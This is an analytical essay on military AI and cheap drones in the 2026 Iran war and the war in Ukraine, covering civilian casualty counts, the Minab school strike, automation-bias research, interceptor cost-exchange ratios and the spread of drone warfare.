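By 3 March 2026, the fourth day of the war, the Iranian Red Crescent had counted 787 dead in Iran, according to a report to the UN Human Rights Council. The investigators also noted early reports of damage to hospitals and schools. HRANA, a US-based human rights news agency, later counted more than 1,700 civilians killed, about 15 percent of them children. That count excludes soldiers, so the accounts that give 1,700 as the total for the whole war are almost certainly too low.

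Those early deaths were a large share of the toll. American forces struck nearly 2,000 of their 13,000 targets, about 15 percent, in the first 100 hours. The Red Crescent's count of 787 deaths is almost half of HRANA's later civilian figure, though the true share is smaller because the Red Crescent included soldiers and HRANA did not. The opening days were still probably deadlier per strike, perhaps because Iranians had not yet left the cities, and perhaps because staff were checking targets in a hurry.

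Human Rights Watch estimated that NATO killed about 500 civilians in Kosovo, a war before AI, with some 23,000 bombs and missiles, or one civilian for every 46 weapons. American forces used around 19,500 weapons in Iran, based on CSIS's average of 1.5 per target. If Israel used as many, the two countries killed one civilian for every 23 weapons, about twice the rate in Kosovo. The comparison is crude because Israel's total is a guess and many Iranian targets were in a capital of nine million people. Still, it counts against the claim that AI made the strikes on Iran safer for civilians.

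American forces are also accused of an attack in the southern city of Lamerd. UN investigators say missiles that scatter tungsten pellets killed 22 civilians there on the first day, at a sports complex and in a residential area. U.S. Central Command denies responsibility.

### The school in Minab

The deadliest reported strike of the war hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the morning of 28 February. Iranian officials counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers (Yeung 2026, *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime*). UN investigators counted 157, including 123 children (Shalev 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*).

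The best available figure is 156 or 157, because it is the most recent and two separate counts nearly agree on it. Earlier tolls were higher. An NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026) in March gave at least 165, and Vision of Humanity gives 175. The best-known number, 168, comes from Iranian state media. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* gives it as the total, but Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, gives it as the number of children and adds 14 adults, for a total of 182. 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026), an Associated Press reconstruction of the attack, found no complete list of the dead and could not establish how many missiles hit the building.

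If HRANA's share is right, about 255 Iranian children had died by the time of its count, nearly half of them at this one school. The average number of deaths per strike doesn't show this concentration. One bad database entry could cause enough deaths to cancel the gain from making thousands of ordinary strikes a little safer.

The entry in this case was many years old. The building was once part of a Revolutionary Guards navy compound. A dividing wall went up between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited by Air Force Times. Images described by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) show new entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017. The school there had its own website. An American analyst flagged the changes in 2019, but the note never reached the people who built the target list because their systems did not share data, according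 to The Decoder's summary of a *Los Angeles Times* report. The file may have stayed out of date partly because the Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplied the data, gave Iran's missiles priority over its navy, as The New York Times (2026) reported.

People also had a chance to catch the error just before the war. Staff received alerts in the Pentagon's target-development software to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Cohen's sources said senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The sources are anonymous, and some plainly disapprove of how Central Command handled the affair, but their claim is specific, and investigators with access to the records could check it.

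In the newest inquiry, published in September, UN investigators found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks at Minab and Lamerd. They also concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a missile that strayed from the base next door. This fits the American sources' account that staff relied on outdated data and mistook the school for part of the base. The strike was precise by the technical definition that Dorsey and Moffett criticise, because the missile hit the building it was aimed at.

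Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports that the investigators also judged American forces to have acted recklessly. Washington rejects the findings and points out that it left the Human Rights Council in 2025. Lawmakers say the Pentagon's own investigator submitted a first report in April. The department has published nothing. Cohen's sources said Central Command had restricted what the investigators learned to a handful of officers. If so, staff still choosing targets in Iran during the summer could not learn from the mistake.

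AI's role in the Iran school strike is less clear than early coverage suggested. *The New York Times* reported that officials investigating the strike looked into whether AI models or other software were to blame, and that Claude does not create targets directly. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and others who trace the error to a list that people compiled over decades. Commanders choose fixed sites such as naval bases long in advance, whereas the military uses image recognition mostly to find unknown or moving targets.

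No public evidence shows that an AI system picked the school. The software may have contributed indirectly by letting commanders plan a first day of a thousand targets, which left less time to update old files. But the list existed before Maven, and a commander who wants to surprise an enemy would be in a hurry anyway. The most telling detail is that users overrode the program's warnings, which is the opposite of trusting a machine too much.

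### Do people trust machine advice too much?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without weighing it properly. Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested for it with simulated decisions to kill in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants saw a quick series of aerial images, each with a symbol marking the people in it as enemies or civilians. They then saw one image again without its symbol and had to say whether it showed enemies or civilians. A robot gave its opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

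The participants did not know that the robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed with them, they usually changed their answer. Their first answers were right about 70 percent of the time, but their final answers were not much better than chance. Making the robot look more human had only a modest effect.

The experiment shows that people readily defer to a machine when they are unsure. It does not show that machine advice makes targeting worse in practice, because real systems do better than chance. A person who is right 70 percent of the time would make fewer errors by always deferring to a machine that is right 90 percent of the time. Trust becomes dangerous when the machine is less accurate than its users believe, or when it makes errors that a person would easily have caught. The participants were also untrained and had nothing at stake. Officers who answer to a court or a commander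 may resist more, though the Lavender testimony suggests that some do not.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a larger test in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human analyst or an AI. People who knew nothing about AI were slightly reluctant to follow it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. Armies that give thousands of staff a new tool and a short course may therefore be creating the group most likely to over-trust it.

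The best-known wartime case involved an older kind of automation. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The radar software had classified the Tornado as an enemy missile, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A Pentagon advisory board later criticised how the army had trained crews to trust the system.

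Witnesses raised similar worries before members of Congress on 16 September 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. They said human approval may not guarantee control over decisions that AI has shaped, because the software leaves less time to step in. Lack of time is only part of the problem, since the pace over Iran did not by itself force anyone to decide in seconds, and people in the experiments deferred to the machine without such pressure. Requiring a person to approve each strike does little good if that person has no way to find out that the machine is wrong.

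### How software could save lives

The school in Minab is also the best argument for using more AI. Albergotti writes that software comparing old and new satellite images could have spotted the new wall, and that even an internet search would have turned up the school. Reviewers looked over the targets 24 to 48 hours before such strikes, but normally asked for a computer comparison only if they had already noticed something odd.

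Running the comparison on every target would take little work. Suppose the software flagged 5 percent of the first day's thousand targets, and an analyst needed an hour to clear each one. Ten people could finish those 50 hours of work in a morning. Albergotti goes too far in calling this an error AI would be unlikely to make, since image recognition has also failed, in Somalia and in the snow of Ukraine. But a program that only raises doubts about targets can be allowed many more mistakes than one that proposes them, because its false alarms take up an analyst's time rather than killing people.

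Such alerts can save lives only if commanders cannot quietly ignore them. One way to ensure this is for the software to remove a target from the list when its file gets too old, and to keep it off until a named person has verified it again. Commanders would object because this would take some targets out of an opening attack.

Software could also improve the collateral damage estimate, the forecast of how many bystanders a strike will kill. The *New York Times* investigation of Gaza found that Israeli officers often used a crude model that guessed the number of people in a building from phone use across the neighbourhood. A program that counted people entering and leaving the building on drone video would do better. Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski of CNA, an American research organisation, proposed such tools in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), including alerts when civilians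 walk into the target area after staff have made the estimate. A better forecast protects people only if the limit on expected bystander deaths is low, since a limit of 20 would still allow a strike accurately forecast to kill 18.

The other promised gain is time. If staff spend an hour on each target, 50 minutes of it on paperwork, software that cuts the paperwork to 5 minutes could leave 55 for checking. The same staff could instead keep checking each target for 10 minutes and process four times as many. Commanders decide how to use the saved time, and in a war they are under pressure to process more targets.

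In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, Summers (2026) argues that before allied governments finish building AI into targeting, they should agree which judgements must stay with people. Under British doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. A lawful strike can still split a coalition or turn a village against the army that depends on it for information. A model trained on past strikes would learn little about either risk, because the records show what a bomb hit but rarely what the neighbours did afterwards.

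Both kinds of judgement also need staff, and in 2025 the Pentagon moved to close the offices it had set up a few years earlier to reduce civilian harm. That decision had nothing to do with AI, which is another reason not to blame the software for everything that went wrong in 2026.

### Soldiers on both sides

The wars against Iran and Venezuela were among the safest ever fought for the stronger side's soldiers. No Americans died in Caracas, and at least seven died in roughly the first ten days of the war against Iran. AI explains only a small part of this, since NATO lost nobody in combat over Kosovo in 1999, long before frontier AI existed. Control of the air and the ability to strike from far away protect a state's soldiers much more than software does.

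An attacker whose own people are safe can, in principle, take more care. An uncrewed drone can circle over a house for hours until the children have left for school, while a pilot under fire wants to drop the bomb and leave. But safety also makes it easier to keep striking, and the law requires the attacker to take care whether or not its own people are at risk.

In Ukraine, the stronger state has lost more soldiers. CSIS estimated in January 2026 that Russia had suffered about 1.2 million casualties, counting killed, wounded and missing, against 500,000 to 600,000 for Ukraine. Drones now cause most Russian losses. According to Ukrainian figures reported by Vision of Humanity, drones killed or seriously injured more than 240,000 Russian soldiers in 2025, an average of about 20,000 a month. In March 2026 they caused 96 percent of 35,551 Russian casualties, or about 34,000.

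The 96 percent is probably too high. Ukraine credits its units with hits they can prove on video, which favours drones over artillery because drones film their own attacks. RUSI estimated more cautiously in early 2025 that drones caused 60 to 70 percent of the damage to Russian equipment, though this is a different measure. Drones' share has probably grown since then, as Ukraine has built many more of them. That share also doesn't measure AI's role, because people still steer most of these drones by remote control, and the software that some carry takes over only for the last few hundred metres.

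UN monitors found that short-range drones caused 27 percent of civilian deaths in Ukraine in January 2025, more than any other weapon. Many of the victims lived near the front line around Kherson, where Russian operators attacked cars, buses and people on foot. The operators could see their targets on live video, so better image recognition would not have saved anyone they had chosen to kill.

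## What can a weaker state do with cheap drones and missiles?

A weaker state can use cheap drones and missiles to make a war expensive for a stronger one, destroy equipment worth far more than the weapons that hit it, and slow an advancing army. These weapons have done much less to stop a bombing campaign or win territory. Iran's attacks in 2026 needed very little AI, but software that steers a drone through the last few hundred metres of its flight has become useful to Ukraine.

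### What it costs to stop a Shahed

For most of the history of guided weapons, an army could have a few accurate weapons or many inaccurate ones. *First Ukraine, Now Iran*, by Horowitz and Kahn, uses the term "precise mass" for accurate weapons cheap enough to fire in large numbers. Iran's Shahed-136 drone is the standard example. It has a foam and plywood body, a 50-horsepower engine and a warhead of 40 to 50 kilograms, according to Newswav's *The US is using repurposed Iranian drone technology to attack Iran*. It can fly up to 2,000 kilometres. Russia said in 2026 that it aimed to build up to 1,000 of its own version every day, about twice the number of Long-Range Anti-Ship Missiles that the American company Lockheed Martin hopes to build in a year.

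The cost-exchange ratio is what the defender spends to stop an attack divided by what the attacker spends on it. A Shahed drone costs $20,000 to $50,000. A Patriot interceptor, the American missile that Gulf states also rely on, costs about $3.7 million, and crews normally fire two at each target. The Coyote, a small American interceptor, costs $125,000. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* says Ukraine builds interceptor drones for $2,000 to $4,000 and reports that more than 60 percent of them succeed. At a 60 percent success rate and $3,000 per drone, a crew needs 1.67 attempts on average to stop a target, which costs about $5,000.

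| Defence against one Shahed | Cost to the defender | Ratio if the Shahed cost $20,000 | Ratio if it cost $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Patriots | $7.4 million | 370 | 148 |
| One Coyote | $125,000 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| Interceptor drones until one hits | about $5,000 | 0.25 | 0.1 |

A defender who shoots down Shahed drones with Patriot missiles spends hundreds of times as much as the attacker. If the defender uses interceptor drones instead, the attacker spends four to ten times as much as the defender, provided the crew has time to try again after a miss. If the crew has time for only two attempts, 16 percent of the Shaheds get past.

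The cost-exchange ratio leaves out the value of what the drone would have hit. Suppose a Shahed is heading for a $300 million radar like the one Iran destroyed in Jordan. Two Patriots cost about 2.5 percent of the radar's value, so firing them makes sense if the drone has more than a 2.5 percent chance of destroying it. If the drone is heading for an empty warehouse worth $1 million, the Patriots cost over seven times what they save. Comparing prices is a poor guide when the target is a building full of people. One drone attack early in the war killed six American service members.

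The answer changes again when interceptors are scarce. Suppose the battery guarding the radar has 40 Patriots and expects no more for a week. If it fires two at each drone, 20 Shaheds, worth about $700,000 in all, can use up all 40. Firing the last pair at a drone therefore risks losing the radar to a ballistic missile the next day. A sensible commander would save those Patriots for the ballistic missile and either shoot at the drones with something cheaper or let some of them through.

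Production limits the defender more than price does. Firing two Patriots at each of the 4,400 drones that Iran launched before the ceasefire would have taken 8,800 missiles, and Lockheed built only about 600 in 2025. The United States has a far larger economy than Iran, so it can better afford an unfavorable cost ratio, but it can't increase interceptor production quickly, even with more money.

### Iran's campaign

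Iran's launches were heaviest at the start. CSIS counted 867 drones and 339 missiles aimed at Gulf states on 1 March, then 190 to 392 drones and missiles a day for the rest of the week. The United Arab Emirates took more than half of the week's attacks. About 85 percent of the weapons aimed at the Emirates and Saudi Arabia were drones, while 68 percent of those aimed at Qatar, which hosts a large American air base, were missiles. CSIS thinks Iran chose drones to keep up steady pressure cheaply and missiles where speed mattered.

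According to Feldstein, Iran had fired more than 1,300 missiles and launched more than 4,400 drone attacks by the April ceasefire. The Washington Institute's *Iran’s Drone Strategy (Part 1)* reports that defenders stopped about 90 percent of the drones, which means roughly 440 got through. Defending against so many at once also led Kuwaiti air defences to shoot down three American F-15E fighters by mistake.

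Iranian strikes damaged or destroyed at least 228 military structures and pieces of equipment. Besides the radar in Jordan, Iran destroyed an E-3 parked at a Saudi base. The $540 million aircraft watches the sky for hundreds of kilometres around. Iran also hit more than eighty energy sites in the region and severely damaged about a third of them. Its targets included the Ruwais refinery in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia's largest crude oil plant, at Ras Tanura. The attacks cut Qatar's exports of liquefied natural gas by 17 percent, costing it about $20 billion a year in revenue. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz using mines and small boats as well as drones and missiles.

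Everything Iran launched before the ceasefire cost between $1.4 billion and $2.8 billion, based on the drone prices in the table and Feldstein's estimate of $1 million to $2 million per ballistic missile. The lost Qatari gas alone is worth several times that. But the war was far more expensive for Iran than for the United States. *Iran war has cost $38 billion, depleted two-thirds of US missile interceptors* (Oliverio, 2026) reports a Congressional Budget Office estimate that American military costs had reached about $38 billion by September. That is a little over 0.1 percent of the American economy, while the damage to Iran by mid-May was worth more than half a year's output. The American and Iranian figures leave out the Gulf states' losses.

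Interceptors were the defenders' main weakness. Countries in the region fired more than 800 Patriots in the first days, which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said was more than his country had used in four years of war. American forces had used about 1,000 by late April, while shooting down more than 1,700 missiles and drones, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Iran War Has Cost $25 Billion So Far, Pentagon Says*. If crews fired the Patriots in pairs, they could have stopped only about 500 of those targets that way, so they must have stopped most of them with other weapons. The $7.4 million example is therefore a worst case that crews avoided more often than the ratio suggests.

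US interceptor stocks still ran low. By late July the United States had used about 65 percent of its Patriots and had as few as 759 of the most advanced type left, according to ABC News' *US stockpile of Patriot interceptors diminished by some 65%, think tank estimates* (2026). Those figures imply that it had used about 1,400, which would take nearly eight years to replace at the current rate of 183 a year. CSIS has estimated three years or more, and Lockheed plans to raise its total output to 2,000 a year by 2027. Army Times (2026) reported that the United States also had between 234 and 278 interceptors left for THAAD, which stops ballistic missiles at higher altitudes.

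American commanders have begun to ration interceptors. In July Iran attacked at least nine American outposts with mixtures of drones and ballistic missiles, and three soldiers died at a base in Jordan. *Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses* (Turse, 2026) cites an unnamed American official who said that crews now let some Iranian missiles land when they judge that nobody will die. *The interceptor crisis behind the Iran war pause* (Crissy, 2026) links a pause in the fighting in late July to the shortage of interceptors.

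Park, in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, is less impressed by Iran's results. Iranian attacks damaged bases and killed people, but they did not reduce American and coalition operations. Turse and Park can both be right, because Iran made its enemies spend more and accept more damage while American aircraft went on bombing. In May, CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* judged that the United States still had enough munitions for any plausible course of the Iran war, and that the danger lay in a possible war with China. The shortage affected Ukraine sooner. Reuters' *Factbox-What is the Patriot missile system and why are supplies depleted worldwide?* (2026) describes Ukraine urgently seeking Patriots against nightly Russian ballistic missiles while some European governments kept theirs. Iran's campaign thus helped to leave Ukraine, also the weaker state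 in its war, more exposed to Russian attack.

Bombing reduced Iran's drone attacks but did not end them. By the end of March, American officers said that launches had fallen by more than 90 percent, and the US military later estimated that it had damaged or destroyed as much as 85 percent of Iran's drone arsenal and industry. Iran moved its launches to tunnels, industrial sites and other hiding places, and still launched 20 to 50 drones a day in early April and about 137 on the day of the ceasefire. American forces had better sensors and software than the coalition that hunted Scuds in 1991, but they too reduced launches without finding every launcher.

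Iran's results also depended a good deal on geography. Russia launched more than 10,000 similar drones at Ukraine over nearly the same period, and defenders stopped a similar share, yet Iran's smaller campaign had larger economic effects. The Washington Institute attributes this to the short distances in the Gulf, where refineries, ports and air bases are 100 to 300 kilometres from Iranian launch sites. Ukraine had also had four years to repair, disperse and protect its power stations. A weaker state is unlikely to match Iran's results if its enemy keeps nothing valuable within easy reach.

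### How much of this needed AI

Hitting fixed targets with cheap drones takes very little AI. A Shahed drone follows a route that its crew programs before launch, using satellite navigation to stay on course. To hit a refinery or a runway, the crew needs only its coordinates, which anyone can get from a commercial satellite image. Antennas that resist jamming improve the drone's accuracy without any AI. Debris found in the Emirates suggests that Iran may have used at least one Russian-built version with a jam-resistant system called Kometa-M. If so, Iran got back an improved copy of a drone it had supplied to Russia.

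Iran's strikes became more selective. In the first days many drones flew at well-known landmarks such as high-rise buildings, and later ones hit fuel tanks, radars, ports and parked aircraft. Iran only had to change its plan to hit a refinery, but to hit an E-3 on the tarmac it had to know that the aircraft was there that day. The Russian targeting help that Feldstein suspects would have mattered most for targets like the E-3. Russian analysts may have used image recognition to find the aircraft, but they could also have spotted a 46-metre aeroplane on a known air base by eye.

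Iranian staff could have used a downloaded language model to sort reports or plan routes, but no public evidence shows whether they did. Even if they did, the satellites and drones would have mattered more than the model. AI would help Iran most against targets that move, such as ships and mobile air defence batteries, because a drone on a fixed route misses a target that has moved since the route was set.

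Onboard AI may help defenders more than attackers in this kind of war. An interceptor drone has to find a small aircraft in the air, often at night, and steer into it while jammers interfere with the radio link. This is much harder than flying to fixed coordinates, as a Shahed does. CSIS recommends software that recognises the target and finishes the approach, along with trained crews and a network of radars and microphones to show them where to look.

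### Ukraine's drones

Ukraine produced 3 million drones in 2025 and planned more than 7 million for 2026, Feldstein writes. Most are small quadcopters that a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera. They carry about as much explosive as a mortar shell for a few kilometres, which makes them closer to guided ammunition than to aircraft. Ukraine also built more than 100,000 interceptor drones in 2025, and by December its army was receiving nearly 950 a day. If crews could use all of them and 60 percent succeeded, they could stop about 570 Shahed drones a day. Russia hopes to build 1,000 Shaheds a day.

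Jamming is the main problem for the quadcopters, because Russian jammers are strongest near the vehicles they protect. With onboard guidance, the pilot marks the target from a distance, before the jammers cut the link. A small computer on the drone then compares each camera frame with the last, works out how far the target has drifted from the centre, and steers to re-centre it. The computer doesn't need to identify the target.

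The best-known estimate of the benefit is in Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), which reports that such guidance raises the share of drones that hit from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. To be 90 percent sure of at least one hit, a unit has to send 15 drones if 15 percent hit, but only two if 75 percent hit. Sending fewer drones also takes fewer trained pilots, who are harder to replace.

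The improvement is probably real but smaller in practice. RUSI estimated in early 2025 that only 20 to 40 percent of Ukraine's piloted attack drones reached their targets, and onboard guidance doubles to quadruples that rate. Many of the high figures also come from developers and from units that like their products. The software can lose a target that drives behind trees or home in on a decoy, and a hit often only damages a tank. By Bondar's account, about 10,000 of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine bought in 2024 had AI guidance. The share has almost certainly grown since, but AI cannot explain what Ukrainian drones achieved in the first three years of the war.

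Optical fibre is a low-tech alternative to AI guidance. Since 2024 both Russia and Ukraine have flown drones that trail a hair-thin fibre back to the pilot, sometimes for 20 kilometres or more. Jammers cannot affect the link, so a person can steer all the way to the target. The fibre adds weight and can snag or break, but for many attacks it makes AI guidance unnecessary.

Ukraine's most spectacular strike relied heavily on planning and took 18 months to prepare. On 1 June 2025 its security service opened the roofs of wooden cabins on trucks parked near Russian air bases and launched 117 small drones at the bombers. One of the bases, Belaya in Siberia, lies more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Pilots steered the drones over Russian mobile phone networks, and the service said that software took over on some of them when the signal failed. Ukraine claimed 41 aircraft hit and $7 billion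 in damage. American officials gave a safer estimate of up to 20 aircraft hit and about ten destroyed. Russia no longer builds some of these bombers, so it cannot easily replace them. But it kept firing missiles at Ukrainian cities, and that summer it launched its largest drone raids yet.

Cheap weapons have changed more at sea. Ukraine had almost no warships left after the first weeks of the war. It sank the Russian cruiser *Moskva* with two missiles in April 2022, then built small uncrewed boats packed with explosives that pilots steer by satellite link. In August 2023 Ukraine opened a shipping route for its grain, and by that autumn the threat from boats and missiles had led Russia to move most of its Black Sea Fleet from Crimea to ports farther east. Ukraine only had to make the western Black Sea too dangerous for Russian ships, not control it. In early 2024 groups of uncrewed boats sank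 a missile corvette, a landing ship and a patrol ship within about five weeks.

Ukraine achieved these results with Western money, satellite communications and American intelligence, and Iran probably had Russian help. The drones are cheap, but weaker states often depend on a richer partner to know where to send them.

### Has there been a drone revolution?

Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) argue in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* that drones have changed war less than their admirers claim. They dispute three common beliefs: that drones slip past air defences and so favour the attacker, that cheap drones narrow the gap between strong and weak, and that drones make close combat unnecessary. They describe air warfare since the 1960s as a contest between hiding and finding, in which each side tries to detect the other without being detected. An army that does this badly loses its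 aircraft, with or without pilots in them. Doing it well requires jammers, radars, air defence missiles and trained people, and these are expensive.

They tested the beliefs on the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh and found support for none. Defence Industry Europe's *Drone warfare* reports their finding that drones worked only for skilled, well-equipped forces fighting much weaker ones, and worked less well once the enemy had advanced air defences.

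Enthusiasts for cheap drones most often cite the 2020 war in Nagorno-Karabakh. Azerbaijan attacked to recover territory that Armenian forces had held since the 1990s. Its drones included the Turkish TB2, which drops small guided bombs, and the Israeli Harop, which circles until it finds a radar and dives into it. Azerbaijan also sent old biplanes over the front so that Armenian air defences would fire at them and reveal their positions. Its videos of burning tanks spread worldwide, and open-source researchers counted well over a hundred Armenian tanks lost.

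Azerbaijan was the stronger side in its 2020 war with Armenia. Its economy was more than three times the size of Armenia's, and it had spent years of oil revenue on modern weapons. Most of Armenia's air defences were Soviet designs from decades earlier that struggled to detect or reach Azerbaijan's TB2 drones. Drones helped Azerbaijan use these advantages to gain ground faster, but it still needed infantry to finish the war. In November its soldiers climbed through wooded ravines, largely on foot, and took the hilltop town of Shusha in close fighting while fog kept many drones away. Armenia accepted a ceasefire within days. Azerbaijan lost about 2,900 soldiers in six weeks, which suggests that drones did not win the war on their own.

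The evidence since 2022 supports Calcara and colleagues' argument that large drones are vulnerable. A footnote limits the argument to aircraft of more than 600 kilograms, such as the TB2 and the American MQ-9 Reaper. Ukraine's TB2s did well in the first weeks of the Russian invasion, then largely disappeared from the front as Russia organised its air defences. *Air Defense and the Limits of Drone Technology* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) cited that war as further evidence that such drones are vulnerable. The United States later lost two dozen Reapers, worth more than $700 million, to Iran, whose air defences it had supposedly broken.

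The argument is weaker for Shaheds and quadcopters, which an army expects to lose. A TB2 has to survive to be useful, but a Shahed only has to reach its target, and it was enough for Iran that one in ten did. Horowitz and Kahn similarly object to calling all of these weapons "drones", since a Reaper does the work of a surveillance aircraft and a Shahed that of a cruise missile. Much of their disagreement with the sceptics disappears once each side specifies which weapon it means. The second belief, that drones narrow the gap between strong and weak states, was mostly false for the TB2 and is partly true for the Shahed.

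Cheap drones also take skill to use well. Ukraine's interceptors depend on specialised units, constant training and Delta, software that combines reports from many sensors, and CSIS concludes that the hardware alone gives no real advantage. Yemen's Houthis are a partial exception. Using Iranian designs and their own derivatives, they cost shipping companies and the US Navy billions of dollars in the Red Sea, according to an article Horowitz co-wrote for War on the Rocks. But merchant ships are large, slow and mostly unarmed, and the Houthis could succeed just by alarming the ships' insurers.

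### Imposing costs and holding ground

Iran's drones destroyed radars and refineries, but Iran did not take any territory or try to. Such strikes may be enough for a government that wants to outlast a bombing campaign, but they are no use to one that wants to retake a lost province.

In Ukraine, drones have made the ground on both sides of the front, often to a depth of 10 to 20 kilometres, so dangerous that vehicles seldom cross it in daylight. The danger to vehicles helps whichever army is defending, but small groups of infantry still have to hold the trenches. Where Ukraine has run short of infantry, Russian soldiers have slipped between positions on foot despite the drones.

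The same strip also hinders Ukrainian attacks. Ukraine's summer 2023 offensive gained only a few kilometres in most places, although minefields and the lack of air cover did more than drones to stop it. In August 2024 Ukrainian brigades with armoured vehicles surprised the Russians and took roughly 1,000 square kilometres of the Kursk region. Russian crews then used fibre-optic drones to attack the Ukrainians' one good supply road, and by the spring of 2025 Ukraine had lost nearly all of that ground.

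## Does the weaker side's gain from cheap AI last?

Some of the Russian crews that cut the Ukrainians' supply road in Kursk belonged to Rubicon, a drone centre that Russia's defence ministry had created months earlier. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026) describes it as one of the Russian military's most important developments of 2024 and 2025. Ukraine had been ahead in small attack drones, but Russia had caught up. Since 2022, when either side has taken the lead in one type of drone, the other has usually copied or countered it within a few months to a year. The weaker side still keeps part of its gain, because vehicles near the front have become more vulnerable now that both armies have the same drones.

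### What an army needs besides the drone

Adoption capacity means the money, skills, organisation and supplies that an army needs to turn a technology into military power. Michael Horowitz developed the idea in his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, which argues that the spread of a new way of fighting depends on how much it costs and how far an army has to reorganise to use it. Expensive innovations spread slowly and favour states that are already powerful, while cheap ones threaten those states, especially if civilian factories already make the parts. Innovations that demand heavy reorganisation give the first army to master them a longer lead, because rivals can buy equipment faster than they can reorganise.

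Chavez's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power* describes Horowitz's cases. Aircraft carriers require a lot of money and reorganisation, so most navies bought submarines and anti-ship missiles to threaten carriers instead of building their own. Suicide bombing costs little but requires a different kind of organisation. Al-Qaeda adopted it, but long-established groups such as the Provisional IRA never did. An old force can also be a burden. When Britain's *Dreadnought* made earlier battleships obsolete, Germany gained ground because it had fewer old ships to replace.

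A headquarters system such as Maven resembles an aircraft carrier, since it needs satellites, secure networks and thousands of trained staff. A drone that steers itself with a commercial chip costs little and requires moderate reorganisation. Horowitz's theory therefore implies that cheap drones should threaten leading powers, and that a weak state's lead should last about as long as its opponent takes to change its habits.

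A critical *Book Review* in the *Yale Review of International Studies* argues that Horowitz's theory defines organisational capacity so loosely that a researcher may end up inferring it from success. The reviewer also thinks Horowitz neglects motive, since North Korea built nuclear weapons with one of the world's poorest economies. Ukraine's experience supports the point about motive. Its army had Soviet habits and little money, but the country faced conquest, and in 2024 it created a separate military branch for uncrewed systems. Units also earn points for hits they can prove on video, and can spend those points on equipment.

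Andrea and Mauro Gilli were more sceptical about drones. In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), they studied surveillance drones, armed drones and munitions that circle before they strike, and found that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to build or adopt them. France tried for about fifteen years to build a long-range surveillance drone, then bought American Reapers in 2013. In *Why concerns over drone proliferation are overblown* (The Diplomat, 2016), they compared counting a country's drones to counting its trains without looking at its railways. Most countries had no communications satellites, so they could not fly drones much beyond 100 kilometres, and even rifle fire could bring the drones down.

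Later events undercut two of Gilli and Gilli's examples. They noted that Turkey had not managed to build its own Predator and that Iran had a long record of showing off fake weapons. In 2020 Azerbaijan used Turkish TB2s to destroy Armenian tanks, and in September 2022 Russia began firing Iranian Shaheds at Ukraine. Gilli and Gilli had also assumed that each army would have to build its own supporting infrastructure. But a Shahed needs no radio link to reach a fixed target, and Ukraine relied on phone networks, a commercial satellite service and its allies for most of its infrastructure.

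They were right about large drones, as they argued again in 2022 with Calcara and colleagues. In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare – A Ten Year Review*, Kreuzer revisits his 2014 predictions, which used adoption-capacity theory, and concludes that advanced long-range drones have spread little and small tactical ones widely, largely as he expected. Small drones can spread very fast. Kempkey and colleagues report that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022, and reached 260 in the first half of 2023.

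### Move and counter-move over Ukraine

Jamming ended several of Ukraine's early advantages. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in 2024 that satellite-guided Excalibur artillery shells hit about 70 percent of the time when Ukraine first used them, but that after six weeks Russian jamming had cut this to 6 percent. Small radio-piloted drones gave Ukraine an advantage for longer. Ukraine used them in large numbers from about the middle of 2023, but by the following winter Russia was building them at a similar or greater rate, and both armies were putting jammers on their vehicles. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025, since updated), an economics paper, cites one account that about nine in ten strikes with exploding drones fail because of jamming or range.

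Engineers looked for ways to avoid the radio link. Russia was the first to fly fibre-optic drones in significant numbers, in 2024, and Ukraine took about a year to field its own on a similar scale. By September 2026, fibre-optic drones made up 70 percent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth, according to Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026). In November 2026, Russian forces stepped up their use of a larger model, a Molniya drone that trails a fibre and flies at about 50 metres, according to NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026).

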